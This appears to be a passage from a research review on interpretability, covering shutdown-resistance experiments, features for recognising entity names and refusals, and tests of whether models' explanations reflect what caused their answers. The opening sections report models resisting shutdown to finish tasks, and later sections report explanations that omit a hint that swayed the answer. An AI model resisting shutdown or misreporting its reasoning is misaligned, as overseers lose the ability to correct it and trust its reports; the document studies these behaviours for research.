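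Calling the problem ambiguity also obscures the difference between an instruction with two meanings and a conflict between two clear instructions. "After the politician signed the bill" has two meanings, but "Allow yourself to be shut down" doesn't, and the model can understand both of its instructions and still face a conflict between them. If it then puts the maths first because a shutdown would prevent it from finishing, it has worked out that staying on is useful for its task. Many people who worry about self-preservation mean this kind of behaviour, where a model resists shutdown as a means to whatever goal it has been given. On that view, the model resisted because staying on was useful, and nothing stopped it because the priority between the instructions was unclear. The two explanations compete only if self-preservation means wanting to survive as an end in itself.

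Palisade published a follow-up while the DeepMind team was writing up its results. Palisade had also tried clearer instructions, which reduced the resistance but didn't eliminate it. The DeepMind team then tested Palisade's clarified prompts in its own environment and found them less effective than the prompts it had written. The team took this as confirmation that small changes of wording matter a great deal. It could equally mean that the success of one wording doesn't generalise.

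Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026) have since reported more than 100,000 trials across thirteen models in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*. They agree that the strength and clarity of the instruction affect the behaviour, but some models interfered with shutdown in up to 97 per cent of trials even when explicitly instructed not to. A rate that high is hard to attribute to vague wording, though an explicit instruction can still leave unstated whether it takes priority over the task.

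Schlatter and colleagues also found that models were consistently less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message. The position of a sentence doesn't change what it means, so ambiguous wording can't explain this difference. It may be unclear which part of the prompt takes precedence, or the models may give more weight to whatever is closest to the task.

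### What an internal test would add

All this evidence comes from editing prompts and reading the models' written reasoning. The DeepMind team read what Gemini wrote after the shutdown warning. Whenever it failed to comply, it mentioned needing to finish its task or at least keep its progress, and in a third of those runs it also wondered whether the warning was part of the challenge. There were fewer failures when the model had been instructed to comply, but it wondered this in 89 per cent of them. Gemini 2.5 Pro itself did the counting, and people checked a sample.

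The written reasoning fits the explanation well and may be accurate, but the fit isn't enough to show that it is, because Claude's chain of thought about the cosine looked sensible too. A model could also write about finishing its task because that is normal in such a setting.

If Gemini complies under the clarified instruction, it may have no representation of avoiding shutdown, or it may have one that the instruction overrides. These cases look identical from outside, but a test of the model's internal features could distinguish them. Researchers would first need to find features for the task, the priority of instructions and the model's own shutdown, and check each on prompts where its meaning is clear. They could then record the shutdown features on the original and clarified prompts. If these features promote resistance on both, and the clarified instruction only adds a stronger effect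 in the opposite direction, then the ambiguity allowed an existing tendency to affect the model's behaviour.

Patching could test directly whether ambiguity about priority causes the behaviour. The researchers would write two instructions of the same length, one putting the shutdown first and the other putting the maths first, and copy the features for priority from one run into the other. If ambiguity is the cause, this should change the model's compliance even though the prompt stays the same, and copying unrelated features should not. The researchers could run a similar comparison with features for being in a test, because Gemini often wrote that the situation might be a trick. If a model treats the whole thing as a puzzle, its behaviour is little evidence of what it would do if the shutdown were real.

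## Whether a model declines to answer because it does not recognise a name

Researchers have run patching tests of this kind on the more ordinary case of a chat model declining a factual question. When a user asks which sport Michael Jordan plays, Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Basketball". When the user asks about Michael Batkin, it apologises and writes that it can't find a definitive record of him. The obvious explanation is that the model recognised Jordan's name but not Batkin's, though it might also be cautious about any question about a private person, or it might recognise a name but fail to recall the fact.

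### Features for known and unknown names

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for this recognition in Gemma 2 2B. They took basketball players, films, cities and songs from the public database Wikidata and had the model complete facts about them, such as who directed *12 Angry Men*. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong, and discarded the rest. "Known" therefore means that the model can answer questions about the entity, which is not quite the same as recognising its name.

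For each SAE feature, they measured the share $f$ of names on whose last token the feature was active, and compared the two groups:

$$s_{\text{unknown}} = f_{\text{unknown}} - f_{\text{known}}$$

A feature for known names should score high on the reverse difference. Some features might only separate famous basketball players from obscure ones, so the researchers ranked each feature by its lowest score across the four types. They also dropped any feature that was active on more than 2 per cent of random text. The best feature for unknown names responds to "Michael Joordan" and to the made-up Beatles song "Turquoise Submarine", while the best feature for known names responds to "Michael Jordan" and "Yellow Submarine".

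The SAE was trained on the base model, before fine-tuning taught Gemma to act as an assistant and to decline some questions, but its features still affected the chat version. On 100 questions about unknown entities, adding the unknown-name direction at the token positions from the end of the name to the end of the prompt made the model decline nearly all of them. Adding the known-name direction made it decline slightly less often, and in one example led it to invent facts about a basketball player who doesn't exist. The added vector was about twice as long as the residual stream vector, so the edit made up most of the resulting vector.

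A second experiment avoids that problem. Ferrando and colleagues changed the model's weights so that no component could write anything along the unknown-name direction, and the model declined far less often. This is good evidence that the direction matters, but the edit also removes whatever other features and components would have written along it, at every layer and every token.

They also found a possible mechanism for the effect. Some attention heads in the later layers move facts about a name to the end of the prompt, and these heads attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Steering with the unknown-name feature reduced their attention even to known names, so the steered model may decline partly because it has retrieved fewer facts about the name.

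Gemma did not reliably report which entities it recognised. When the researchers asked whether it was sure it knew an entity, it leaned towards "Yes" even for unknown ones, and steering with the known-name feature shifted that answer only slightly.

### Declining by default

Lindsey and colleagues made attribution graphs for the questions about the two Michaels. In the graph for Michael Batkin, sports features push the model to name a sport, but a group of "can't answer" features outweighs them. The "can't answer" features are active in texts where an assistant questions a premise or lacks the information to reply. Their main input comes from features that are active in almost any user-assistant conversation, so the model seems to decline by default. Features for unfamiliar names add to that input, and they also seem to be active by default whenever a name appears.

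For Michael Jordan, features for known entities and known answers inhibit the "can't answer" features, and the model answers. If this account is correct, the everyday explanation is more literally true than expected. The model would decline to answer about Batkin because it does not recognise his name and so does not inhibit the "can't answer" features, without having to detect that the name is strange.

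The researchers tested this by activating the "known answer" features on the Batkin question. The model then named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. The explanation predicts such a guess, since the model has no fact to retrieve. Inhibiting the "known answer" features on the Jordan question gave a weaker result. The model sometimes replied with words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified", which suggest uncertainty but aren't clear refusals. Activating the "unknown name" features on the Jordan question wasn't enough to make the model decline.

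Most of these effects required setting the features well above their values on the original prompts. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the features and connections they found capture only part of the mechanism.

The model's default of declining to answer can fail. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which Karpathy did not write. When asked the same about Josh Batson, one of the study's authors, it declined. Some of the "known" features from the Jordan question were weakly active for Karpathy, and strongly inhibiting them eventually made the model decline. So the model seems to have recognised Karpathy's name, and this recognition seems to have suppressed the refusal even though the model didn't know the answer. A model can recognise a person without knowing a particular fact about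 them, so recognition is not a reliable signal that it knows the answer.

### Steering compared with ordinary values

Both studies changed model behaviour by setting features to values they rarely or never have on ordinary text. In October 2026, Che and Li tested the two features from Gemma 2 2B at values within their natural range.

Che and Li began by repeating the published results. On 800 held-out entities, the known-name feature separated known from unknown entities with an AUROC of 0.874, and the unknown-name feature did so with an AUROC of 0.745. On 400 questions about unknown entities, steering with the unknown-name feature raised the share that Gemma declined from 33 to 79 per cent. They used a language model to classify the replies, after checking it against two human annotators. The original rule, which searched for stock refusal phrases, would have given 92 per cent for the same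 replies.

Next, they fixed the feature's value at only the last token of the name in 400 new questions about unknown entities. They set it to either 15.5, near the 95th percentile of its ordinary activity, or 117.8, the value that the published steering produces at that token. Before this change, the feature's median on these questions was 4.8 and its maximum was 31.7.

Without an edit, Gemma declined 37.0 per cent of the questions. It declined 38.5 per cent with the ordinary value and 49.0 per cent with the extreme one. The ordinary value added 1.5 percentage points, with a margin from −1.2 to 4.2.

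The 1.5 points are not directly comparable with the 46 points from steering, because the steering also edited the tokens after the name. Using the extreme value at the name alone added only 12 points. The two sets of questions are separate random samples, but they come from the same pool, so roughly three quarters of the steering effect probably came from editing tokens outside the name.

The extreme value may work through unusual pathways, as Che and Li warn, but the results of the single-token test would look similar if the feature had the same small effect per unit at every strength. The extreme value is about ten times as far from the median as the ordinary value, and its effect was eight times as large. Under either explanation, the feature's ordinary variation explains very little about when Gemma declines.

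A second test used entities with two names. "What genre is *Battlefield Play4Free*?" and "What genre is BFP4F?" are about the same video game, but the full name is much more common. Across 500 such pairs, Gemma was 11.2 points more accurate with the common name, and the known-name feature was also more active. If that feature produced the improvement, copying its value from the common-name prompt into the rare-name prompt should have raised accuracy by a similar amount. Accuracy fell by 0.2 points. Copying the whole residual stream vector at the same token raised it by 10.6 points, nearly the full difference.

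The whole-vector result shows that Che and Li chose the right token and layer to test, since almost everything that makes the common name more useful is present there. But the vector also contains which game the name refers to, and that information is more useful to a model that can't identify BFP4F than a sense of familiarity would be. The test is therefore decisive against the single feature but gives little evidence about whether some other part of the vector represents recognition.

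To check whether ordinary values are too weak to change anything in this model, Che and Li fitted a refusal direction, following a method that Arditi and colleagues developed in 2024 for refusals of harmful requests. They used pairs of prompts that differed only in an instruction to answer or to refuse, and set the activation along the direction to its average value for refusals. This edit, made at one layer and on the last token of the prompt, raised refusals by 29 points on 100 held-out prompts.

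This positive control shows that the method can detect an effect at ordinary values. It doesn't show that recognition should have an equally visible effect, because the last token of the prompt comes just before the model starts its reply. The control also concerns a different kind of refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared directions for 11 sets of refusals and found that they differed. The directions for refusals on safety grounds were more similar to one another than to those for refusals about a model's limitations.

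### Installation, removal and rescue

Che and Li then measured how much of the natural difference in behaviour a feature accounts for. Each known name has a partner, an unknown name in the same type of question. Let $k$ stand for the questions with known names and $u$ for those with unknown names, and let $z_k$ and $z_u$ be the values that the feature has on them. $D(q,z)$ is the share of questions $q$ that the model declines when the feature has value $z$. The natural contrast is the difference between the two groups without any edit:

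$$\Delta_{\text{nat}} = D(u,z_u) - D(k,z_k)$$

Installation gives the known name the feature value from the unknown name. Removal does the reverse:

$$\text{installation} = \frac{D(k,z_u) - D(k,z_k)}{\Delta_{\text{nat}}}, \qquad \text{removal} = \frac{D(u,z_u) - D(u,z_k)}{\Delta_{\text{nat}}}$$

For downstream rescue, the researchers edit an earlier layer in a way that changes both the feature and the behaviour. They leave that edit in place, restore the feature to its original value at the later layer, and measure how much of the behaviour returns. With $D_{\text{edit}}$ for the share declined after the earlier edit and $D_{\text{restored}}$ for the share after restoring the feature,

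$$\text{rescue} = \frac{D_{\text{restored}} - D_{\text{edit}}}{D(u,z_u) - D_{\text{edit}}}$$

A high score for installation means the feature's ordinary value is enough to produce the behaviour. A high score for removal or rescue means the behaviour depends on the feature, and Che and Li take the larger of these two as the strength of use.

Their results for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct are a convenient worked example. They used a dense direction instead of an SAE feature. To compute it, they took the average vector at the last token of unknown names and subtracted the same average for known names. This direction can use every coordinate of the vector, so it doesn't depend on how an SAE divides the vector into features.

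| Run on 400 pairs | Questions declined |
|---|---|
| Known name, unedited | 120 |
| Known name, with the value from the unknown name | 280 |
| Unknown name, unedited | 299 |
| Unknown name, with the value from the known name | 287 |
| Unknown name, earlier layer edited | 249 |
| Unknown name, earlier layer edited, direction restored | 262 |

The natural contrast is 299 − 120 = 179 questions. Installation raises the number of refusals from 120 to 280, so its score is 160/179 = 0.89. Removal lowers the number only from 299 to 287, so its score is 12/179 = 0.07. The earlier edit reduces refusals by 50, and restoring the direction brings back 13 of them, so the rescue score is 13/50 = 0.26.

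The same calculations for all the features and directions gave the following results.

| What Che and Li edited | Installation | Removal | Rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown-name feature, Gemma | 0.12 | 0.07 | not run |
| Known-name feature, Gemma | 0.05 | 0.20 | not run |
| Dense direction, Gemma | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| Dense direction, Llama | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| Agreement features, Pythia-70M, decoder update | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
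| Agreement features, Pythia-70M, encoder-constrained update | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.56 |

The two published features score poorly. Gemma declined 45 of 148 questions about known names and 86 of those about unknown names, a difference of 41. Installing the unknown-name feature made the model decline 13 questions it had answered and answer 8 it had declined, a net increase of 5 refusals. The score is therefore 5/41, or 0.12, but with counts this small it could plausibly be anything from −0.10 to 0.34. The feature may have no effect or may account for a third of the difference, but it almost certainly doesn't account for most of it.

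Removal for the known-name feature has the highest of the four scores, 0.20. This edit gives an unknown name the high value of a known one, and should be the one that works if familiarity switches off a default refusal, as it seems to in Claude. But the score's margin runs from 0 to 0.39, and Gemma may not share Claude's mechanism.

The dense direction in Gemma did much better than the SAE features on the same 148 pairs. Giving unknown names the direction's value from known names removed 0.61 of the contrast, so part of the problem lies in the SAE features rather than in the idea of recognition. The vector at the end of the name contains information about familiarity that affects whether Gemma declines, and neither published feature captures much of it.

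In Llama, making a known name look unknown raises refusals almost to the usual rate for unknown names, but making an unknown name look known hardly reduces them. In Gemma, making an unknown name look known often gets an answer, while making a known name look unknown has a modest effect. Llama might decline if the name seems unfamiliar or if it retrieves no facts, roughly like an OR gate, and Gemma might decline only when both are true, roughly like an AND gate. Nobody has tested this interpretation, but if it is right, recognition is one of several causes of refusal in both models.

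The low removal score in Llama may have other causes. Later components may compensate for the edit. The tokens after the name may also have received information about its familiarity before layer 15, where Che and Li made the edit. Their result at layer 12 fits this second explanation, because an edit there reduced refusals by 12.5 points while removal at layer 15 reduced them by 3, though the two edits set the direction to different values.

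### Features that pass

A test that every candidate fails might be too strict. Che and Li therefore included a case they expected to pass, the subject–verb agreement features that Marks and colleagues had found in Pythia-70M. When a relative clause separates the subject from its verb, one of the two pathways in the circuit these features form detects whether the main subject is singular or plural and then promotes matching verbs in general. *RelP* (2025), which estimates the effects of features by a different method, confirmed that a small set of them accounts for most of the behaviour.

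Che and Li treated 147 of these features, spread over six layers, as one set. They wrote new sentences because the published test set reused the 20 groups of nouns that Marks and colleagues had used to label the features. They made 232 pairs, such as "The nurse" and "The nurses", from 58 new groups of nouns, and measured the logit of the singular verb minus the logit of the plural verb.

This difference averaged −3.21 after plural nouns and 4.10 after singular ones. Copying the singular feature values into the plural prompts raised it to 3.71, closing 0.95 of the gap. Removal also scored 0.95 and rescue 0.88. Scores were just as high in a related test that used average values instead of matched ones, while random sets of features with the same size and activity moved the difference by at most 0.65. The explanation "it chose *is* because the subject is singular" therefore refers to something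 inside the model that the verb depends on and that is enough to produce it.

The result depends on how the researchers write the values into the model. The simple way, the decoder update, adds the change in each feature's value times its decoder vector:

$$r' = r + W_{\text{dec},S}(a_S^* - a_S)$$

Here $r$ is the residual stream vector, $a_S$ holds the current values of the features and $a_S^*$ holds the target values. The decoder vectors overlap with what the encoder detects for other features, so running the SAE again on $r'$ gives values slightly different from the targets. The encoder-constrained update instead searches for a change to $r$ that gives the target values almost exactly.

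Although it was more exact, the second method reproduced the behaviour less well on installation (0.80) and much less well on rescue (0.56). The rest of the model takes its input from the residual stream, not the SAE's encoder, and the two methods change the residual stream differently. Both methods gave the right verb on nearly every pair, 229 and 230 out of 232, so counting correct verbs alone would not have revealed the difference. A statement such as "these features account for 95 per cent of the behaviour" is incomplete without the method used to write the features in.

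Comparing 0.95 with 0.12 is also somewhat unfair to the entity features. The 0.95 comes from 147 agreement features at six layers, and the 0.12 from one entity feature at one layer. The agreement prompts are also only two tokens long. The model predicts the verb from the edited noun's token, and the other token, "The", is the same in both versions, so it carries no information about the noun's number. A name in a question has more tokens after it, and any of them may carry a copy of whatever the model has recognised. The agreement features show that high scores are possible, but recognition that is real and spread across several tokens might not score as high in a test at a single token.

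At one layer and one token, setting the refusal direction to its average value for answers reduced refusals by 6 points. Removing the direction at every layer and token reduced them by 45. Ferrando and colleagues removed their direction from the entire model, so their large effect is compatible with Che and Li's small one.

### What is left of the everyday explanation

Che and Li's results count against the claim that Gemma declines because one SAE feature is active at the end of the name. That claim is much narrower than "It declined because it did not recognise the name", which doesn't refer to any particular feature. The dense directions still support the broader explanation, because they change both models' refusal rates at ordinary values. The models' outputs also support it, since Llama declined 75 per cent of the questions about unknown names and 30 per cent of those about known names.

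But failure to recognise a name doesn't explain many of the refusals. Gemma also declined 30 per cent of the questions about known names in Che and Li's pairs, so those refusals must have some other cause. The type of question can matter as well. In *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, Brzezinka (2026) found that a newer model, Gemma-4-12B, declined 52 to 64 per cent of the time on real Polish athletes, writers and musicians but only 3 per cent of the time on real cities. Caution about people is a serious rival explanation for that model, but it doesn't fit Gemma 2 2B, which declined unknown cities about as often as unknown players before any edit in Che and Li's steering experiment.

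Familiarity still affects Gemma-4-12B. By adding a dense familiarity direction, Brzezinka could raise refusals on well-known athletes from 24 to 100 per cent, or lower them on unknown and invented athletes from 73 per cent to zero. The vector used to lower refusals was about 13 per cent as long as the residual stream vector, compared with about 200 per cent in the original steering of Gemma 2. Random vectors of the same length never produced a refusal and often turned the output into nonsense. However, the edit acted on every token, including those the model was writing, so Brzezinka doesn't claim that the model's own recognition of a name works through this direction.

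A model can also recognise names with almost no effect on whether it declines to answer. Brzezinka's earlier study, *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026), examined four sizes of Bielik, a family of Polish models. At every size, simple measures of how concentrated the activations were, taken before the answer began, separated famous names from invented ones with an AUROC of at least 0.95. Yet the models declined only twice in 2,520 answers about athletes, two thirds of which concerned obscure or invented people. The smallest model had this near-perfect signal but got none of 42 famous athletes fully right under a strict standard. Training has to link not recognising a name to declining, and in Bielik it apparently didn't.

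Other attempts to control refusals with a single feature have failed. In the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, found a feature at layer 22 that was active on 88 per cent of questions about invented things and on none about real ones. Amplifying it up to 50 times didn't change how often the model declined. Adding a dense direction that separated the two groups perfectly made the model decline less often, the opposite of what its label would suggest. Ferrando and colleagues steered with two other features, so the layer 22 result doesn't contradict theirs.

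Vicentino, in *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, repeated the search in Qwen3.6-27B and found a similar feature, but steering it alone had no effect on how well the model chose when to refuse. Removing 200 features at once had a far larger effect than removing 200 random ones. However, on known entities, wrong answers rose from 62 to 77 per cent and correct ones fell from 8 per cent to none. The edit had passed a null control, the comparison with random features, but it made the model confabulate. Passing such a control doesn't show that a specific edit has the effect the explanation describes.

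In most of these experiments, the known and unknown entities also differ in how much the model can recall about them. When it declines to answer about an obscure player, it is hard to tell whether it did not recognise the name or did not know the answer. Che and Li's pairs of common and rare names are better suited to separating the two, because both names refer to the same thing and the model has the same facts about it either way. But they measured accuracy, and a wrong answer under the rare name isn't a refusal. Researchers could test the everyday explanation directly by counting refusals on the same pairs. If that explanation is right, Gemma should decline more often under the rare name, and copying the dense direction's value from the common name should make it answer, even if the answer is wrong because the model still can't tell which game BFP4F is.

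## Whether a later explanation draws on what caused the answer

Observers supplied the explanations of Gemma's and Llama's refusals. When a model explains its own answer instead, it might write something true because a sensible person would say it, without using whatever produced the answer. The text alone can't show whether the explanation drew on that cause, so researchers have begun to patch activations while the model explains itself.

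### Comparing what the answer and the explanation depend on

Yeo and colleagues, who released their study in October 2024 and published it at a conference in 2025, propose a score for post hoc explanations that they call causal faithfulness. They record a model's answer to a question and its explanation of that answer. Then they change a few words of the question so that a different answer becomes correct, copy the vector at one token $i$ and one layer $l$ from the original run into this corrupted run, and measure how much the probability of the original output $y$ recovers:

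$$C_{i,l}(y) = p_{\text{patched at } i,l}(y) - p_{\text{corrupted}}(y)$$

Repeating this at every layer, and at every token from the first changed word onwards, gives a grid of effects on the answer, $C_a$. A second grid, $C_e$, holds the effects of the same patches on the explanation, averaged over its tokens. The score is the cosine similarity of the two grids:

$$\text{CaF} = \frac{C_a \cdot C_e}{\|C_a\|\,\|C_e\|}$$

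It is 1 if the two grids have the same pattern and around 0 if the patterns are unrelated, and it can fall as low as −1.

The researchers used three datasets. In e-SNLI, a model judges whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. In one example, the answer depends on the word "blue" in the first sentence and "red curtains" in the second, so they replaced "blue". CoS-E has commonsense questions with five options, which they edited to make the most plausible wrong option correct. In ComVE, the model confirms that a statement is illogical, and the corrupted version replaces that statement with a logical one. Every replacement had to have the same number of tokens as the original so that the token positions lined up.

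They scored 100 questions from each dataset on six versions of Gemma 2.

| Gemma 2 model | CoS-E | e-SNLI | ComVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, pretrained | 0.13 | 0.08 | −0.06 |
| 2B, chat | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.44 |
| 9B, pretrained | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| 9B, chat | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| 27B, pretrained | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| 27B, chat | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.51 |

The chat version scored higher than the pretrained one in all nine comparisons, and Yeo and colleagues conclude that training a model to follow instructions tends to make its explanations more faithful. But the pretrained models' prompts included three worked examples, while the chat models' prompts had none. In several of the researchers' examples, the pretrained model's explanation also gave a noisier grid. Any noise lowers the cosine, so a rambling explanation could score badly even if it were true.

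A high score shows that the answer and the explanation depend on the same places in the model in similar proportions, which nobody could learn from the text alone. But some of the similarity comes from the method. If only one word has changed, restoring that word's vector before the first layer restores the whole original input, so this patch has its full effect on both the answer and the explanation. The same would be true of any text whose probability depends on the changed word, including a false explanation or a summary of the question. Yeo and colleagues report no scores for such texts, so it's hard to say whether 0.4 is high.

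The cosine also ignores the overall size of the effects. Suppose three patches raise the probability of the answer by 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the probability of the explanation by 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01. The cosine is 1, although the explanation depends on the patched places only a tenth as much as the answer does. The researchers chose this measure because the probabilities of answers and explanations can have very different ranges.

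Most importantly, the score does not measure whether the explanation correctly describes what the model did, so a wrong explanation can still score highly. When Claude explained that it had carried the 1, its explanation must have depended on the 6 and the 9, as its answer did, but it was wrong about what the model had done with them.

A faithfulness metric should be tested on explanations whose faithfulness is already known. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) built such a test in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*. For example, they alter a model's information about Rihanna to make two versions, one that treats her as a researcher and one that treats her as a lawyer. Both versions should answer no to "Is Rihanna a singer?", but for different reasons. An explanation that calls her a researcher is therefore faithful only to the first version, and a good metric should score it higher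 for that version.

They tested seven metrics on two models and four tasks, and no metric beat chance in every test. The seven included CC-SHAP, the metric most similar to the patching score, but not the patching score itself. CC-SHAP compares how much each input word contributes to the answer and to the explanation. For post hoc explanations, it scored the faithful one higher between 47 and 56 per cent of the time in six of eight comparisons. The other two figures were 35 and 90 per cent, but both came from a task on which the alterations often seemed to have failed.

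These results don't carry over directly to the patching score, which often disagrees with CC-SHAP. For the pretrained 2B model on ComVE, Yeo and colleagues found 0.82 with CC-SHAP and −0.06 with their patching score. They attribute the gap to CC-SHAP running the model on unnatural inputs with words left out. They may be right, but even without this fault, the patching score still needs to pass a test with known answers.

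### A hint that the explanation leaves out

In an experiment published in September 2026, Eftekharizadeh began with a known cause, a sentence placed before the question in each prompt. It states that a domain expert concluded that the answer is option X, and X is always wrong. The questions are multiple-choice and come from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

Without the hint, Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-8B chose X about 22 per cent of the time. Across 2,116 questions, the hint raised that rate by 68, 64 and 65 percentage points respectively. Eftekharizadeh later added a fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, whose rate rose by 30 points.

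The prompt then asks the model why it chose X and ends with "Because", which the model continues for up to 48 tokens. Qwen3-8B attributed the answer to the hint in 6.4 per cent of its explanations, and each of the other three did so in under 2 per cent. Eftekharizadeh checked these figures by reading every explanation that the search for mentions had flagged and screening the rest with much wider searches. The screening found only eight missed mentions among 8,464 explanations. In seven of them, the 48-token limit had cut the text off just before it named the expert, so longer explanations might mention the hint somewhat more often.

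The explanation leaves out a hint that changed the answer, just as Claude's written work on the cosine problem left out the user's suggested answer. The experiment tests whether the model still uses the hint when it produces the explanation.

To find out, Eftekharizadeh compares two prompts that differ only in whether the hint names X or another wrong option, X′. The answer under discussion stays X in both, so any difference concerns the explanation alone. The measurement is the model's probability distribution for the first token after "Because". Let $p$ be that distribution with the original hint, $p'$ the distribution with the other hint, and $p^*$ the distribution after an edit to the model's activations. With $u = \log p' - \log p$, the effect of the edit is

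$$\Delta = \frac{\langle p^* - p,\; u\rangle}{\langle p' - p,\; u\rangle}$$

where the angle brackets mean multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. An edit with $\Delta = 1$ moves the distribution as far towards the other hint's version as changing the hint itself does.

The explanation depends on the hint in a weak sense, since changing the hint in the prompt changes these probabilities a little. That doesn't show what carries the dependence inside the model, or whether it matters which option the hint names. Eftekharizadeh therefore ran three tests for an internal route, each with its own null control.

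### Important components and transplanted activations

A common way to look for a route is to patch the model's components one at a time and see whether a few of them carry most of an effect. This succeeded for the answer in earlier work with a more explicit hint, where the 24 most important of Qwen3-1.7B's 476 components recovered 91 per cent of the hint's effect, 2.85 times as much as random components of the same kinds from the same layers.

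For the explanation, the top 24 components recovered 2.42 times as much as the matched random set, which looks nearly as good. But a component may rank highly because it matters for writing any fluent text. For a separate set of questions, Eftekharizadeh required in advance that the top components recover at least twice as much as random ones and that the effect be at least twice its spread. The figures were 1.85 and 0.57, so neither condition was met.

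This failure is weak evidence about the model. When Eftekharizadeh repeated the analysis for the answer, scoring the whole sequence instead of one position, the ratio fell from 2.85 to 1.28, and a single random component reproduced the full effect. The method thus missed a route that is known to exist, so it could easily miss a weaker one.

In the next test, Eftekharizadeh copied the activations of the components that carry the hint's effect on the answer into the run that produces the explanation. When the donor run had the true hint, the measured movement was 0.194, about a fifth of the effect of changing the hint. On its own, this looks like evidence that the hint reaches the explanation through the activations that influenced the answer.

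A donor run with a different hint gave 0.189. The comparison of donors separates the effect into a generic part $G$, which any donor would produce, and a part $C$ that depends on the hint the donor carries:

$$G = \frac{\Delta_{X'} + \Delta_{X}}{2}, \qquad C = \frac{\Delta_{X'} - \Delta_{X}}{2}$$

For these two donors, $G$ is 0.1915 and $C$ is −0.0025, so nearly all the movement is unrelated to which option the hint named.

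Eftekharizadeh traced the generic movement to a mistake in the set-up: the positions in the two runs did not line up, so the transplant had put states from the hint's words onto words of the question. These models build each token's position into the way attention compares tokens, so a state from one position can disrupt the computation at another. The corrected version replaced the hint with a neutral sentence of the same length, in which the expert reaches no conclusion. With this change, the difference between the donors was −0.0017, with a margin from −0.041 to 0.022. The generic part shrank to −0.005 with a margin that includes zero, although the paper's main text still describes it as clearly nonzero.

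Another donor had a hint that recommended an option that doesn't exist. Its generic effect was about ten times as large as that of the neutral sentence, again with almost no effect specific to the hint. Evidently, telling the model something odd is enough to disturb its explanation. A researcher who used only this donor and didn't compare hints could have mistaken the disturbance for a real transfer of information.

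The transplant test used only 40 questions and one model. Its results are consistent with a hint-specific part of up to about 2 per cent of the effect of changing the hint, but they are evidence against a large hint-specific part by this route.

### A direction for the hint

The most precise test looks for the hint itself in the activations. Eftekharizadeh models the residual stream vector for question $i$ with a hint naming option $c$ as

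$$h_{ic} = \alpha_i + \beta_c + \varepsilon_{ic}$$

Here $\alpha_i$ is the part that depends on the question, $\beta_c$ is the part that depends on the option the hint names, and $\varepsilon_{ic}$ is the remainder. Subtracting the vectors for two hints on the same question removes $\alpha_i$ and leaves approximately $\beta_{X'} - \beta_X$. Scaling that difference to length 1 gives the direction $v$ that separates a hint for X from a hint for X′. An earlier attempt to use one direction for all hints failed, as one might expect when a hint can name any of up to seven options.

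The fit used four fifths of the questions at a time to predict the changes on the remaining fifth, and it explained 94 to 97 per cent of the variation in how the activations changed between hints. The activations came from the last token before the answer, which the explanation can draw on through attention. Eftekharizadeh chose the layer by how well the fit worked there, not by the effect of any edit.

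The two edits were erasing, which sets the activation's component along $v$ to zero, and replacing, which sets that component to its value on the same question with the other hint. The replacement value therefore comes from a real run, as in Che and Li's tests.

| Model | Rise in hinted answer | Explanations that name the hint | Variation explained | Effect of erasing | Effect of replacing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
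| Qwen3-1.7B | 68.3 points | 1.75% | 0.938 | 0.0000 | −0.0002 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 63.8 points | 0.43% | 0.955 | 0.0028 | 0.0000 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.0 points | 6.43% | 0.972 | 0.0000 | 0.0001 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 29.7 points | 1.37% | 0.941 | −0.0006 | 0.0005 |

An effect of 1 would be as large as the effect of changing the hint, so all of these effects are tiny. The direction is also about as easy to recover in Llama-3.2-1B as in Llama-3.2-3B, although the hint changes the smaller model's answers less than half as often. How well a researcher can decode the hint is therefore a poor measure of how much the model relies on it.

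Erasing the hint direction in Llama-3.2-3B produced the largest effect in the table, 0.0028, or 0.28 per cent of the effect of changing the hint. The margin runs from 0.0022 to 0.0035, so the effect is unlikely to be noise. Eftekharizadeh compared it with two controls. One was a random direction, drawn to match how activations usually vary at that point in the model. In three draws, its effects were small and had the opposite sign, and the hint direction's effect was clearly larger each time. Many researchers would have stopped there and reported that the explanation uses the hint.

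The other control was a direction fitted to shuffled labels. Eftekharizadeh randomly scrambled the option letters for each question, then ran the same fitting procedure on the same activations, so the resulting direction no longer corresponds to the option the hint named. Erasing it reproduced 61 to 76 per cent of the effect of erasing the hint direction, although the rule fixed in advance required this share to stay clearly below half.

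The random direction didn't reveal this because it has little to do with hints. The shuffled direction is a mixture of the changes that occur when one hint replaces another, so it disturbs the part of the activations that hints affect. If disturbing that part is enough to shift the first word of the explanation, the real direction will have a larger effect than a random one even if the particular option makes no difference. The real and shuffled edits were about the same size, so a larger edit doesn't explain the shuffled direction's strong effect.

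But the shuffled control may be too strict. Shuffling breaks the match between labels and activations, but the fit still combines the same changes, and over 90 per cent of their variation comes from which options the hints named. The resulting mixture should therefore still carry some information about the hint. Eftekharizadeh's measurements of edit size support this. In Llama-3.2-1B, switching hints moves the activation more than a third as far along the shuffled direction as along the real one, but only about a twelfth as far along the random direction. Erasing the shuffled direction therefore probably removes some real information about the hint. If so, the 61 to 76 per cent shows that the direction for one pair of options does little more than a mixture of directions for other pairs, but not that the explanation ignores the option. Eftekharizadeh doesn't draw that conclusion either, and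 calls the comparison a stress test because shuffling links the options in many more combinations than the real data do.

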